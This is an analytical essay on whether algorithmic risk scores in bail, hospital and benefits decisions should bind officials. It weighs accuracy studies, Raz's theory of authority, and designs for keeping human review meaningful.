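Using the actual outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judge and was not clearly better at preventing new crimes. Whether it was worse overall depends on how much weight each mistake gets. For new crime, the trial clearly favoured the judge only if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that the result was unclear, and no weighting they tried favoured the PSA. The preprint also reports that the PSA alone made significantly more errors overall in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

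### Why the two results differ

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang adjusted the score's cutoff to each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as its designers had set them. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. Part of its poor result may come from this strict cutoff rather than from bad predictions. A judge who overrides the PSA to be more lenient could still be following its ranking of defendants.

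The cutoff probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two places also used different scores and the Wisconsin trial involved a single judge, who may have been unusually good, like the 10% in the other study. The trial's findings also cover only about 40% of the cases it enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The larger study is better evidence about judges in general, but the trial shows that a court cannot assume its own tool, with the cutoff it uses, will decide better than its judges.

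### Old scores and new models

Most risk tools in courts are simple statistical formulas, often decades old in design. Researchers usually use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well these tools rank people. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who misbehaved than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found values between 0.64 and 0.73. This is clearly better than guessing, but the tools still score the wrong person higher in roughly three in ten such pairs.

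Setting a cutoff requires accurate risk estimates as well as a good ranking. If defendants with a predicted risk of 20% misbehave only 10% of the time, the tool may rank them correctly and still lead a court to detain people it should release. Few studies check whether predicted risks match real rates.

Newer methods have not always helped much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas, and found only one advanced system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. In the mid-Atlantic city, the simple point score did almost as well as the kind of model Kleinberg and colleagues had built. One likely reason is that the inputs are only a few facts, such as age and previous arrests, so a more complex model can add little.

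Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, a 2024 language model, decide the Wisconsin cases using the PSA's inputs. Like the PSA, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. Language models have improved a lot since then, but a better one would still have had only the same few facts to base its decisions on.

Giving a current model the whole file would be a more interesting test. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. Most of the "private" information the best judges used was therefore on paper, where a language model could read it too. We can't tell from point-score results whether the model would pick out the useful details, as those judges did, or react to an out-of-state address, as the others did.

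### Doctors and their overrides

The evidence on doctors' overrides is also mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* cites a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors can sensibly depart from guidelines on which of these patients to treat if a patient would benefit unusually much or little. The researchers could measure no such justification for most departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

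Both studies concern written guidelines. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues tested AI predictions with professional radiologists and found that the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. AI systems have improved since then, so the study is better evidence of how doctors use advice than of how good the advice is now.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a review of experiments in many fields, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, suppose an AI diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 80. Both are right about 75 patients, both are wrong about five, and they disagree about the other 20, where the AI is right 15 times and the doctor five. If the doctor sees the AI's diagnoses and chooses correctly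 in half of the disagreements, together they get 85 patients right, which is more than the doctor alone but fewer than the AI alone.

If the doctor accepts the AI's answer in half of those disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right about 85 patients, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, she has to settle more than 15 of the 20 disagreements correctly, so she must overrule it in more of the five cases where she is right than of the 15 where it is right. A better AI makes this harder, because she is right in fewer of the disagreements.

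According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), feedback on outcomes can help people judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. A radiologist may later learn from a biopsy whether she or the AI was right about a tumour, but a bail judge never finds out whether a person she detained would have come back to court.

### Which judges can trust their overrides

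The claim that the algorithm decides better than people is strongest for tasks with one measurable aim, such as bail decisions in the mid-Atlantic city, when the algorithm and judges are compared at the same release rate. Even then, the algorithm outperforms most judges but not all, and this does not mean that its designers chose the right release rate.

A judge can't rely on her confidence or years of experience to tell whether she belongs to the better 10%. Her own record is of limited use because it leaves out everyone she jailed. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the score, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones did.

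## Is binding force legitimate when the algorithm decides better?

Better accuracy gives officials a strong reason to believe a tool's predictions, but it does not by itself entitle anyone to make its recommendations binding. In the mid-Atlantic study, nine in ten bail judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. In practice, Joseph Raz's theory of authority justifies much less than the duty to follow the score that this finding seems to support, because a tool covers only some of an official's reasons and helps only some officials. The theory also barely addresses the defendant, who has to live with the result.

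### Raz's three conditions

Raz calls his theory the service conception because he holds that an authority is legitimate if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in Raz's work. A guide leading a hiker across a glacier can illustrate them.

The normal justification thesis is a test of results. Under it, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second person would better comply with the reasons he already has by treating the first person's directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly. A hiker, for example, has a reason to stay out of crevasses. If he is more likely to do so by stepping where his guide tells him than by judging the snow himself, the guide meets the test.

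Raz's independence condition, from *The Problem of Authority*, is that in the matter at hand "it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". The condition holds when a hiker follows a guide across a glacier, because getting across alive matters more than choosing each step. It does not hold when the hiker chooses a wife, and he should make that choice himself even if the guide were better at judging couples. As Kirby explains, people partly create their own lives through such choices, so they can have a reason to choose for themselves even when they would choose worse.

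Under the dependence thesis, from Raz's earlier book *The Morality of Freedom*, authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to their subjects. A guide who chooses a longer route across a glacier because it passes her cousin's café violates this condition, since the café's income is not one of the hiker's reasons for crossing.

If the guide meets all three conditions, the hiker should not weigh each instruction against his own hunch about the snow, because he would then lose much of the benefit of having a guide. This is why Raz thinks legitimate directives are pre-emptive.

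### The argument for a binding score

Now replace the hiker with a bail judge and the guide with an accurate tool. The argument for legitimacy runs as follows:

1. The judge complies better with the reasons of her job by following the tool than by relying on her own judgement.
2. In bail, a correct decision counts for more than the judge's deciding personally.
3. The tool's recommendations rest on the reasons she ought to act on.
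4. Directives that meet these conditions bind the people they are meant for.
5. So the tool's recommendations bind the judge.

If this is right, an audit that makes the recommendations hard to refuse only pushes the judge towards what she should do anyway. It matters little here whether the authority belongs to the software or, more plausibly, to the people who adopted it.

### The reasons a tool leaves out

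In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley (2023) counts piecemeal justification among the core parts of Raz's theory, meaning that a body can have authority over one matter but not another. The argument for binding algorithms therefore suits bail much better than sentencing, where a judge who followed a forecast of reoffending would comply better with one of her reasons but might comply worse with the others.

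Some tools, such as the Polish profiles with their preset shares, do not rest on the official's reasons. Kirby reads the dependence thesis strictly, so that the authority itself must try to weigh the subject's reasons. A scoring program does not try to do this, but its designers might, and then the question is whether they did it well.

Even a tool that takes the right reasons into account may deserve only to be believed, not obeyed. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reconstructs an exchange about a case devised by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Darwall imagines a financial expert who would manage his retirement savings better than he would. He would do best to follow her directives, and no other reason counts against doing so. The normal justification thesis seems to give her authority over him, yet she plainly has no right to order him to invest.

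Raz agreed that she has no such right, but denied that the case refutes him. The expert has epistemic authority, so Darwall should believe what she tells him about pension funds. Once he believes it, she no longer knows better than he does what he should do, and the normal justification thesis no longer applies. McBride does not try to decide whether this reply succeeds, but points out that it assumes a conditional instruction, "If you are going to invest in a pension fund, choose this one." To tell him unconditionally to invest, she would need to know far more about his life.

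The same gap separates a prediction from a recommendation. Suppose a judge learns from a reliable score that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court. She can believe the score, but it contains no instruction to obey. The recommendation "Detain him" also decides for her how much risk is too much, and a good record of prediction cannot show where that threshold should be. Raz's own reply therefore implies that accuracy gives the judge reason to believe the tool's predictions but does not bind her to follow its recommendations.

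Raz thinks instructions can do more than inform people when they solve a coordination problem or fix a vague boundary. Drivers need a rule about which side of the road to use, and it hardly matters which side. Bail decisions have a similar problem. If one judge detains everyone above a 15% risk and another everyone above 35%, a defendant at 25% goes home or to jail depending on which judge hears the case. A common cutoff would end this inconsistency, and each judge would have a reason to follow it even if she would have chosen a different one.

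This is probably the best case for a binding recommendation that Raz's theory allows, but it rests on the need for a common cutoff. A cutoff of 20% would meet that need as well as one of 30%, so someone with the standing to choose between them still has to do so.

### Judges who override well

Suppose a court has 20 judges who each hear 100 cases a year. By following the tool, 18 of them would each make four fewer mistakes a year, and the other two would each make four more. Requiring all 20 to follow it would prevent 72 mistakes and cause eight, which is a good reason for the court to make the rule. But the normal justification thesis applies to each judge separately, and the two stronger judges would comply less well with the reasons that apply to them if they followed the tool, so the thesis alone does not make the tool binding on them.

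Neither group can easily tell which it is in. Raz holds that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. A judge in this court can know that the odds are nine to one against her, but it is unclear whether that counts as knowing that the tool has authority over her. Placani (2021) argues more generally that there are good reasons to doubt that people can satisfy Raz's condition.

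A sensible judge would still follow the tool on those odds. The harder question is how strictly to follow it. Quigley argues that Raz's reasoning supports an automatic but defeasible habit of obedience, because such a habit is likely to produce better outcomes than excluding one's own reasons altogether. Lange (2025) reaches a similar view about belief in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. On this view, users should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but hold back if the question lies outside its tested domain, if it shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence the system probably did not consider.

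The opposing view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that any half-measure lowers accuracy. Either view can be right, depending on how people use the exceptions. Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 cases. A disciplined judge departs from it only in the five cases where she has information the tool could not have. If the tool would have been right in two of those and she is right in four, her total is 87. A less disciplined judge sees special circumstances in 25 cases and departs from the tool in all of them. If the tool would have been right in 20 of those and she is right in 15, her total is 80, and she would have done better to follow the tool every time.

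When an algorithm's advice is binding in practice, people can't use the first judge's five exceptions. Raz's theory supports such binding force only where people would misuse the exceptions so badly that it is better to have none, even though some would be justified.

### A decision the law gave to a person

The independence condition seems easy to meet in a courtroom. A judge does not shape her own life by deciding who goes to jail, so her wish to decide for herself matters little compared with a defendant's liberty. But she also has a legal duty to decide, which does not depend on her autonomy. A tool can help her decide correctly, but it cannot fulfill her duty to personally consider the defendant.

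Raz gives a partial answer in a passage that Kirby quotes. He argues that people who follow an authority keep their "ultimate self-reliance", because their own judgement led them to recognise that authority, just as it leads them to use technical devices. A judge who studies a score's record and then decides to rely on it for the risk of flight has used her judgement. The argument is weaker if the law requires her to judge each case herself, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in the Loomis case when it barred judges from treating a risk score as determinative.

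German constitutional law is stricter about who may decide. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that only officials whose appointment traces back to parliament may exercise sovereign powers, and that interfering with someone's freedom or property requires an explicit basis in a statute. The state can sometimes delegate powers to private bodies, but it has to justify the exception, for instance by their superior expertise. Greater accuracy can therefore help justify delegating a decision, but it does not transfer the decision by itself.

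There is also a practical reason to want officials who can refuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on the capacity for resistance inside its own institutions, where officials with different views and incentives oppose one another. US immigration officers put up little resistance when their agency removed the release recommendation from its software. Officials used to following an accurate tool without question would have been no better placed to notice that someone had changed its purpose.

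However, the freedom to resist an algorithm's advice also lets judges favour white defendants, as happened in Virginia. Resistance protects people only when officials resist for good reasons, and many do not.

### Two hospitals with the same tool

Even if staff should follow the tool, it is worrying if they do so out of fear, because they would follow a bad tool too.

Imagine two hospitals, St Anne's and Riverside, which use the same software to decide which patients need treatment for sepsis. The software is right for 90 patients in 100, and the nurses alone would be right for 80. In both hospitals the nurses follow the software almost every time. At St Anne's they follow it because a chart in the staff room compares its decisions with the laboratory results each month, and they have seen that it is right more often than they are. At Riverside nobody has seen such a chart, and the nurses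 follow the software because managers question anyone who doesn't.

In March both laboratories replace a machine, and the software misreads the new results. It is now right about only 60 patients in 100. For a month patients at both hospitals suffer equally. Then the chart at St Anne's shows the drop, the nurses go back to their own judgement, and they are again right about 80 patients in 100. At Riverside the audit continues, and there are 20 more mistakes per 100 patients than at St Anne's.

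A defender of Raz could reply that his test concerns whether following the software serves the nurses' reasons, not why they follow it. Until March it served those reasons equally well in both hospitals. A speed limit does not lose its legitimacy because many drivers obey it only where there are cameras, and Kirby notes that someone can reliably do what reason requires from fear of punishment. After March the software fails the test in both hospitals, so Riverside's audit is enforcing something that has no authority, but on this view the audit is not what removed that authority.

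The reply is correct but incomplete. While the software works, the audit even has an advantage, because some nurses at St Anne's will overrate their own judgment and keep overriding the software, which harms their patients. But Raz also requires that subjects can find out whether an authority is legitimate, and Riverside's nurses have no way to do that. Kirby shows that some of Raz's writings suggest subjects must actually believe that an authority meets the conditions, while others suggest they need not. If they must, the Riverside nurses were never under legitimate authority, even in February; otherwise, they were under it in February without knowing it.

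Suppose Riverside put up the same chart and kept the audit. The nurses could then see that the software deserved to be followed and, in April, that it no longer did. Most would probably still comply mainly from fear, but they would have grounds to ask managers to suspend the rule. So each nurse's motive matters less than whether anything in the hospital would end the pressure once the reasons for it were gone.

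Fear also tends to make only some of a tool's advice binding. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 of 100 defendants, and a judge on her own would also detain 20, ten of them the same people. If she is afraid to reject advice to detain but feels free to reject advice to release, she will detain all 30. The tool's good record then doesn't justify her decisions, because neither she nor the tool alone would have detained so many. Immigration officers showed this pattern. Anyone who defends binding force by citing a tool's accuracy has to show that people follow all of its advice.

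### The wrong kind of reason

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) raises a more basic objection than his pension example. He argues that better compliance with one's own reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority. If a rich aunt offers you £1,000 to believe that it is raining, you have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is raining. Similarly, if a judge would do better by treating a score as an order, she has a reason to treat it as one, but that does not show that the score has any right to be obeyed.

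On Darwall's account, real authority involves accountability to someone. *The Second Person Standpoint*, a review of Darwall's earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who ignores it makes a mistake and also, in some sense, wrongs the sergeant. A judge who ignores an accurate score may make a mistake too, but if she wrongs anyone, it is the defendant or the public that gave her the job, not the score.

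Raz's defenders can answer that people who ignore an algorithm are accountable to those harmed. A nurse who ignores a reliable alert without looking at the patient has to answer to that patient, including for disregarding the alert's reliability. This seems right, but it makes her accountable for treating the patient well, not for obeying the alert, and she could meet that duty by checking carefully and then rejecting the alert. She is accountable for obeying only if someone entitled to instruct her, such as the hospital, tells her to follow it.

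Darwall's objection therefore counts heavily against the idea that a tool gains a right to be followed because it is good, but much less against an institution that already has the right to direct its staff and decides to use a good tool.

### The person on the receiving end

As the argument uses them, Raz's conditions concern the official. A defendant facing jail, or a patient whose insurer is about to stop paying for a bed, is not being given a directive that helps them act on their own reasons. The tool's benefit to the judge does not explain why the defendant should have to accept its cutoff.

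Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, treat legitimacy as a relation between the people who wield power through an automated system and the people subject to it. In an example close to Darwall's, you are an excellent investor and care about a friend who is hopeless with money. You would make better decisions, but this "in no way entitles you" to manage your friend's finances.

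Raz could accept that verdict, since his independence condition leaves people to decide about their own money. Bail is different, because somebody other than the defendant has to decide. But the example still shows that deciding better does not by itself entitle anyone to decide, so authority over bail needs some further basis.

Stone and Mittelstadt separate three questions about power, which they take from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who may exercise it, how they should exercise it and what they may use it for. They say that writers on automated decisions often miss this distinction. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how power is exercised. They don't explain why Magistrate Smith, and not somebody called Joe, may set a defendant's bail. A court that buys a more accurate tool has improved how it decides. But if the supplier's cutoff now settles cases, the court has also changed who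 decides, shifting power to the supplier's engineers, who have never stood for election or sworn an oath.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the example of COMPAS, Northpointe's risk tool. Influencing bail decisions across many American jurisdictions used to require going through legislatures and courts, but Northpointe's chief executive can do it by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another. Lazar (2024) nevertheless accepts, in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, that people can properly govern by algorithm if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do it. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that authority is necessary because, if those who exercise power in an institution lack authority within it, its members are not governing themselves.

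One reply is that people care about procedure only because they expect it to produce good results. An experiment by Engel and colleagues lends this some support. Participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax to one of ten organisations. They could pay to have the organisation chosen by vote instead of at random. The more influence a voting rule gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most also believed, correctly, that the others would vote for organisations they found acceptable. Engel and colleagues concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the outcome they preferred.

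But the experiment measured what people want, not what would justify power over them. It also depended on agreement about what a good outcome was. Defendants, victims and taxpayers disagree about how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. A vote or a statute can settle that disagreement in a way that more accurate predictions cannot. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* makes the same point against Raz's theory, arguing that his normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

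Stone and Mittelstadt consider three possible sources of the entitlement to make binding decisions. Consent rarely works, because a defendant cannot choose a court that does not use a risk tool. Reasons that every reasonable person would accept do not settle how to trade one kind of error against another. Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation, in which people have equal influence over the decision, is more promising. In the journal version, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2025), they accept that consent and shared reasons can legitimate some systems, but still find democratic authorisation the most widely applicable.

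Stone and Mittelstadt limit their demand for authorisation. They assume that power which is already legitimate does not need authorising again, so a bank that lawfully sets the terms of its loans may not need a vote before it uses a score. New authorisation is necessary when automation gives power to someone new or changes what the old decision-maker can do. Illegitimate power can also be worth tolerating for a time. They give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government had no right to rule but was still justified in enforcing the law against murder. By the same reasoning, if a court found that an unauthorised cutoff was sparing hundreds of people needless detention, it might be right to keep the cutoff until lawmakers could act.

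### Does software have to meet human standards?

The arguments above apply to algorithms the standards that philosophers developed for human rulers. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, doubts that those standards carry over with the same force. A familiar argument holds that government by algorithm would be illegitimate because nobody could understand its decisions. Volkov argues that opacity in human rulers is wrong because of what follows from it, such as failing in their obligations to the public or violating its rights. An algorithm does not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so its opacity cannot make its rule illegitimate in the same way. Volkov concludes only that critics of government by algorithm need new arguments, not that such government would be acceptable.

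The doubt has some force against a system that no human runs, but much less against an advisory tool, because humans are still involved. The judge has a duty to give reasons, the insurer has promised that physicians will decide, and the manager chose to audit departures from the tool's advice. If they cannot explain a decision because it came from a score they don't understand, they fail in their own obligations. It would be strange if an official could escape a duty by letting a tool decide for her.

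### Open and covert binding force

In the invented benefits office, the manual calls the score "for information", but the audit makes staff hold payment at 15 or above. If the score leads to better decisions than caseworkers make on their own, the office could defend the practice by its results, and perhaps claim that staff ought to follow the score anyway. The practice still could not meet what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. A claimant who complains will be told that a caseworker decided. The caseworker can truthfully say that she only did what the auditors expect, and the managers can point to the words "for information", so nobody has to justify the threshold of 15.

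Now suppose the head of the office publishes a signed rule that staff must hold payment on claims that score 15 or above, unless they have spoken to the claimant and cleared up the problem. The office also publishes the share of held claims that turned out to be sound, and reviews the cutoff every year. The score is the same and staff may hold nearly the same claims, but a claimant can now argue that 15 is too low, a councillor can ask why the office chose it, and a caseworker no longer has to sign a judgement she did not make.

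Publishing a rule does not give an organisation powers it lacks. The head of a benefits office can usually tell staff how to process claims, and a hospital can set a protocol for sepsis. But an insurer that openly told its staff to end nursing care on the predicted day would still be breaking its promise that clinicians decide, and a court administrator cannot override a statute that leaves bail to the judge by publishing a rule. Those changes need the consent of whoever set the terms of the promise or made the law. Kentucky's legislature had the power to attach a recommendation to a risk score, and it did so openly while leaving judges free to refuse.

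Advice sometimes becomes binding in a way that nobody could openly adopt as a rule. For example, nobody decided that judges should adhere more closely to advice to detain when an election is near, and no legislature would pass a law requiring it.

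## Can an organisation keep a tool advisory?

An organisation can keep a tool advisory, but telling staff that they have the final say is not enough. It also has to remove whatever makes it hard for them to disagree with the tool, such as lack of time, extra paperwork for overriding it or fear of blame. Researchers have tested some of the remedies, mostly on volunteers, and the ones that work tend to be slow or unpopular. An organisation that will not adopt them may do better to make the tool's output openly binding.

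### Why a human reviewer may be no safeguard

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around such a restriction on automated decisions by having a person approve everything. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and most of the research Green reviews found that they can't. None of the documents that call for meaningful input defines it precisely.

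Green's second objection is that these rules give organisations and suppliers an excuse for bad tools. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the suppliers also blamed the system's users, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praises the precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics object.

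Green finds the same problem in the Loomis ruling. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that must not change any.

Others think oversight can work if organisations design it properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that bad oversight gives people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. They judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and describe three increasingly difficult ways for a person to do this: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to do better than either would alone. Green's evidence counts mainly against the two harder ones. Gaube and colleagues also want oversight at several levels, so that a radiologist can correct one report while a developer watches for errors across thousands.

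*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, an understanding of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The caseworker who held a sound claim because of the audit met the second requirement and, formally, the first. She did not meet the fourth because she was trying to stay out of trouble, and more training would not have changed that.

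### Deciding before the output appears

Recording a judgement before seeing a tool's output is a remedy for accepting that output without examining the case. Even experts need help to avoid this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

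*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several designs that initially withheld an AI system's suggestion. The 199 online participants had to find the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate. When the AI was wrong, 64% of answers followed it if the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, compared with 48% if they were withheld at first. Correct answers on those questions rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right.

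Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56% and 57%. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the gain on those alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. People must therefore have done about five points worse on the questions where the AI was right. They also found the slower designs more complex and tended to prefer the designs with which they did worse when the AI was wrong.

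Later results are mixed. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people who had to write their own answer first found it too much effort, and relied more on the AI when they no longer had to. The paper recommends asking for a first answer only when the AI is unsure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce the effect of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) examines ophthalmologists' views on similar measures.

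Berger and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the person never sees the AI's answer. The person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, another person breaks the tie. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, because tiebreakers sided with the AI when it was correct more often than advised people followed correct advice. In their data, people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, so 100 cases would need about 133 human decisions. The first person also never has to explain overriding the AI, since they see no advice.

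### Reasons, time and protection from blame

If people must give a written reason only when they disagree with a tool, agreeing is easier. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend asking for reasons whether people agree or disagree, and auditing agreements as well as disagreements. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence for it. Green includes written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still had to evaluate.

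Writing reasons also takes time. Three minutes on each of 100 files would take the caseworker five of her 30 hours a week. Her office could remove the same imbalance with less work by choosing files for audit at random, so that departing from the score would no longer make an audit more likely.

People may also copy their reasons from the software. In an experiment with 752 people, reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust the AI and agree with it more, and make less use of what only they knew. A form that asks "What did you learn that the software could not know?" would be harder to fill in by copying.

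Caseload limits give caseworkers more time, but they are expensive. The caseworker who had time to examine only 20 of her 100 files would need four colleagues to examine the rest, which could easily cost more than the tool saves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about supervising AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the time available for each decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If the time is too short, it recommends moving the action out of the approval queue and letting the system act within fixed limits.

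Time alone does not help someone who fears the consequences of an override. An employer can promise not to punish a reasoned override that turns out badly, but it can't promise that voters or juries will do the same. In the earlier bail example, fear of blame led a judge to release people against advice only when their risk was below 5%, although the right cutoff was 20%. If two-thirds of the expected penalty came from her employer and the employer removed that share, her cutoff would rise only to 10%.

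A recorded first judgement might give her some of the missing protection, since mock jurors were less inclined to blame a radiologist who had first read the scan without AI. But an employer that promises to protect overrides will also protect some bad ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' overrides made things worse, so the promise needs to come with feedback on how their decisions turned out.

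### A prediction without a recommendation

An organisation can also show the risk score without recommending an action. According to McLaughlin and Spiess, if a judge already sees the full score and fears departing from advice, adding a recommendation can only distort her decision. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions.

Leaving out the recommendation does not remove all the pressure, because a doctor may read a high score as an instruction to order a test. Green and Chen also found in an experiment that a bare score changes how much weight people give to risk. Without a common cutoff, two judges may treat the same defendant differently.

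*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even designs holding back the recommendation usually explain only the machine's decision. It proposes support built around the hypotheses the person is considering. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask what in the scan counts for and against it, without first seeing the software's recommendation. Green considers tools of this general kind promising but wants more evaluation.

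### Silence in doubtful cases

McLaughlin and Spiess also show that a tool can help by withholding its score when it is close to the cutoff. In one of their examples, the software and the judge each have a number between 0 and 1, and the defendant's risk is the average of the two. Needless detention and harmful release each have a loss of 1, so the judge should release anyone with a risk below 50%. If she expects an extra loss of 0.5 for a harmful release when the software's number is above one half, she will release such defendants only if their risk is below 40%.

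Suppose the software gives 100 defendants a number of 0.52, and the judge's own numbers for them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She should release the 48 for whom her number is below 0.48, but the extra loss makes her release only 28, so she jails 20 too many. If the software shows nothing whenever its number is near the middle, she treats its number as one half, expects no extra loss and releases 50, which is two too many.

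The judge learned little from the exact number, but it put her under as much pressure as a much higher one would have. At 0.9, withholding the number would do more harm than the pressure, because the number is much more informative there. In this example, the best range centred on one half for withholding the number is about 0.36 to 0.64, which removes about a quarter of the harm that the extra loss causes. A judge who feared no extra loss would only lose information.

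A tool that recommends one of two options can also be allowed to answer "don't know". McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if this answer puts no pressure on the judge, a designer can always set the recommendations so that the judge does at least as well with the tool as either she or the machine would alone.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied people checking facts and found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, while showing them the AI's full prediction. This differs from McLaughlin and Spiess's result partly because McLaughlin and Spiess's gain comes from removing the fear of departing from the tool, whereas the fact-checkers' main problem was that they trusted their own judgement too much. An organisation therefore has to know why its staff follow or ignore a tool before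 it can decide whether to withhold the output.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that decides when to show people information by estimating how much it reduces their errors. Information that cuts the error rate from 30% to 20% would be shown, while information that raises it from 10% to 15% would be hidden. On benchmark data, the method did better than always or never showing the information, but in two studies with real users its advantage varied between tasks.

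Withholding some advice also changes how people treat the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had an AI withhold its advice on randomly chosen personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts then accepted more of the remaining advice, apparently because they found it less of a burden to judge, while other people tended to accept less. Withholding advice could therefore make a tool's other recommendations more influential with confident professionals.

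### Testing whether a reviewer has real power

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight by reviewers who lack the capacity to review. They want organisations to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need, and to track the quality of overrides.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch and comparing their override rate with the machine's error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is a useful safeguard. Suppose a hospital plants 20 wrong recommendations among 1,000, and two reviewers each override 50, a rate of 5%. One catches 14 of the planted errors, while the other overrides at random and catches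 about one.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests that clinics record the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then count how often the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one.

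These tests are better at measuring whether reviewers have the skill and time to catch errors than whether they are afraid to override the tool. A reviewer may catch every planted error because she knows managers want her to find them, yet be afraid to override the tool in an ordinary case.

### Making the tool openly binding

If reviewers fail such tests and the organisation can't fix the cause, their signatures mislead the people affected. The organisation could instead publish a rule defining what the tool decides, name a person who answers for it and can suspend it, and provide an appeal. Green thinks decisions made mainly or solely by an algorithm may suit tasks that need little discretion, provided the tool is trustworthy. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence for any human oversight it proposes, and then win public approval.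 Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

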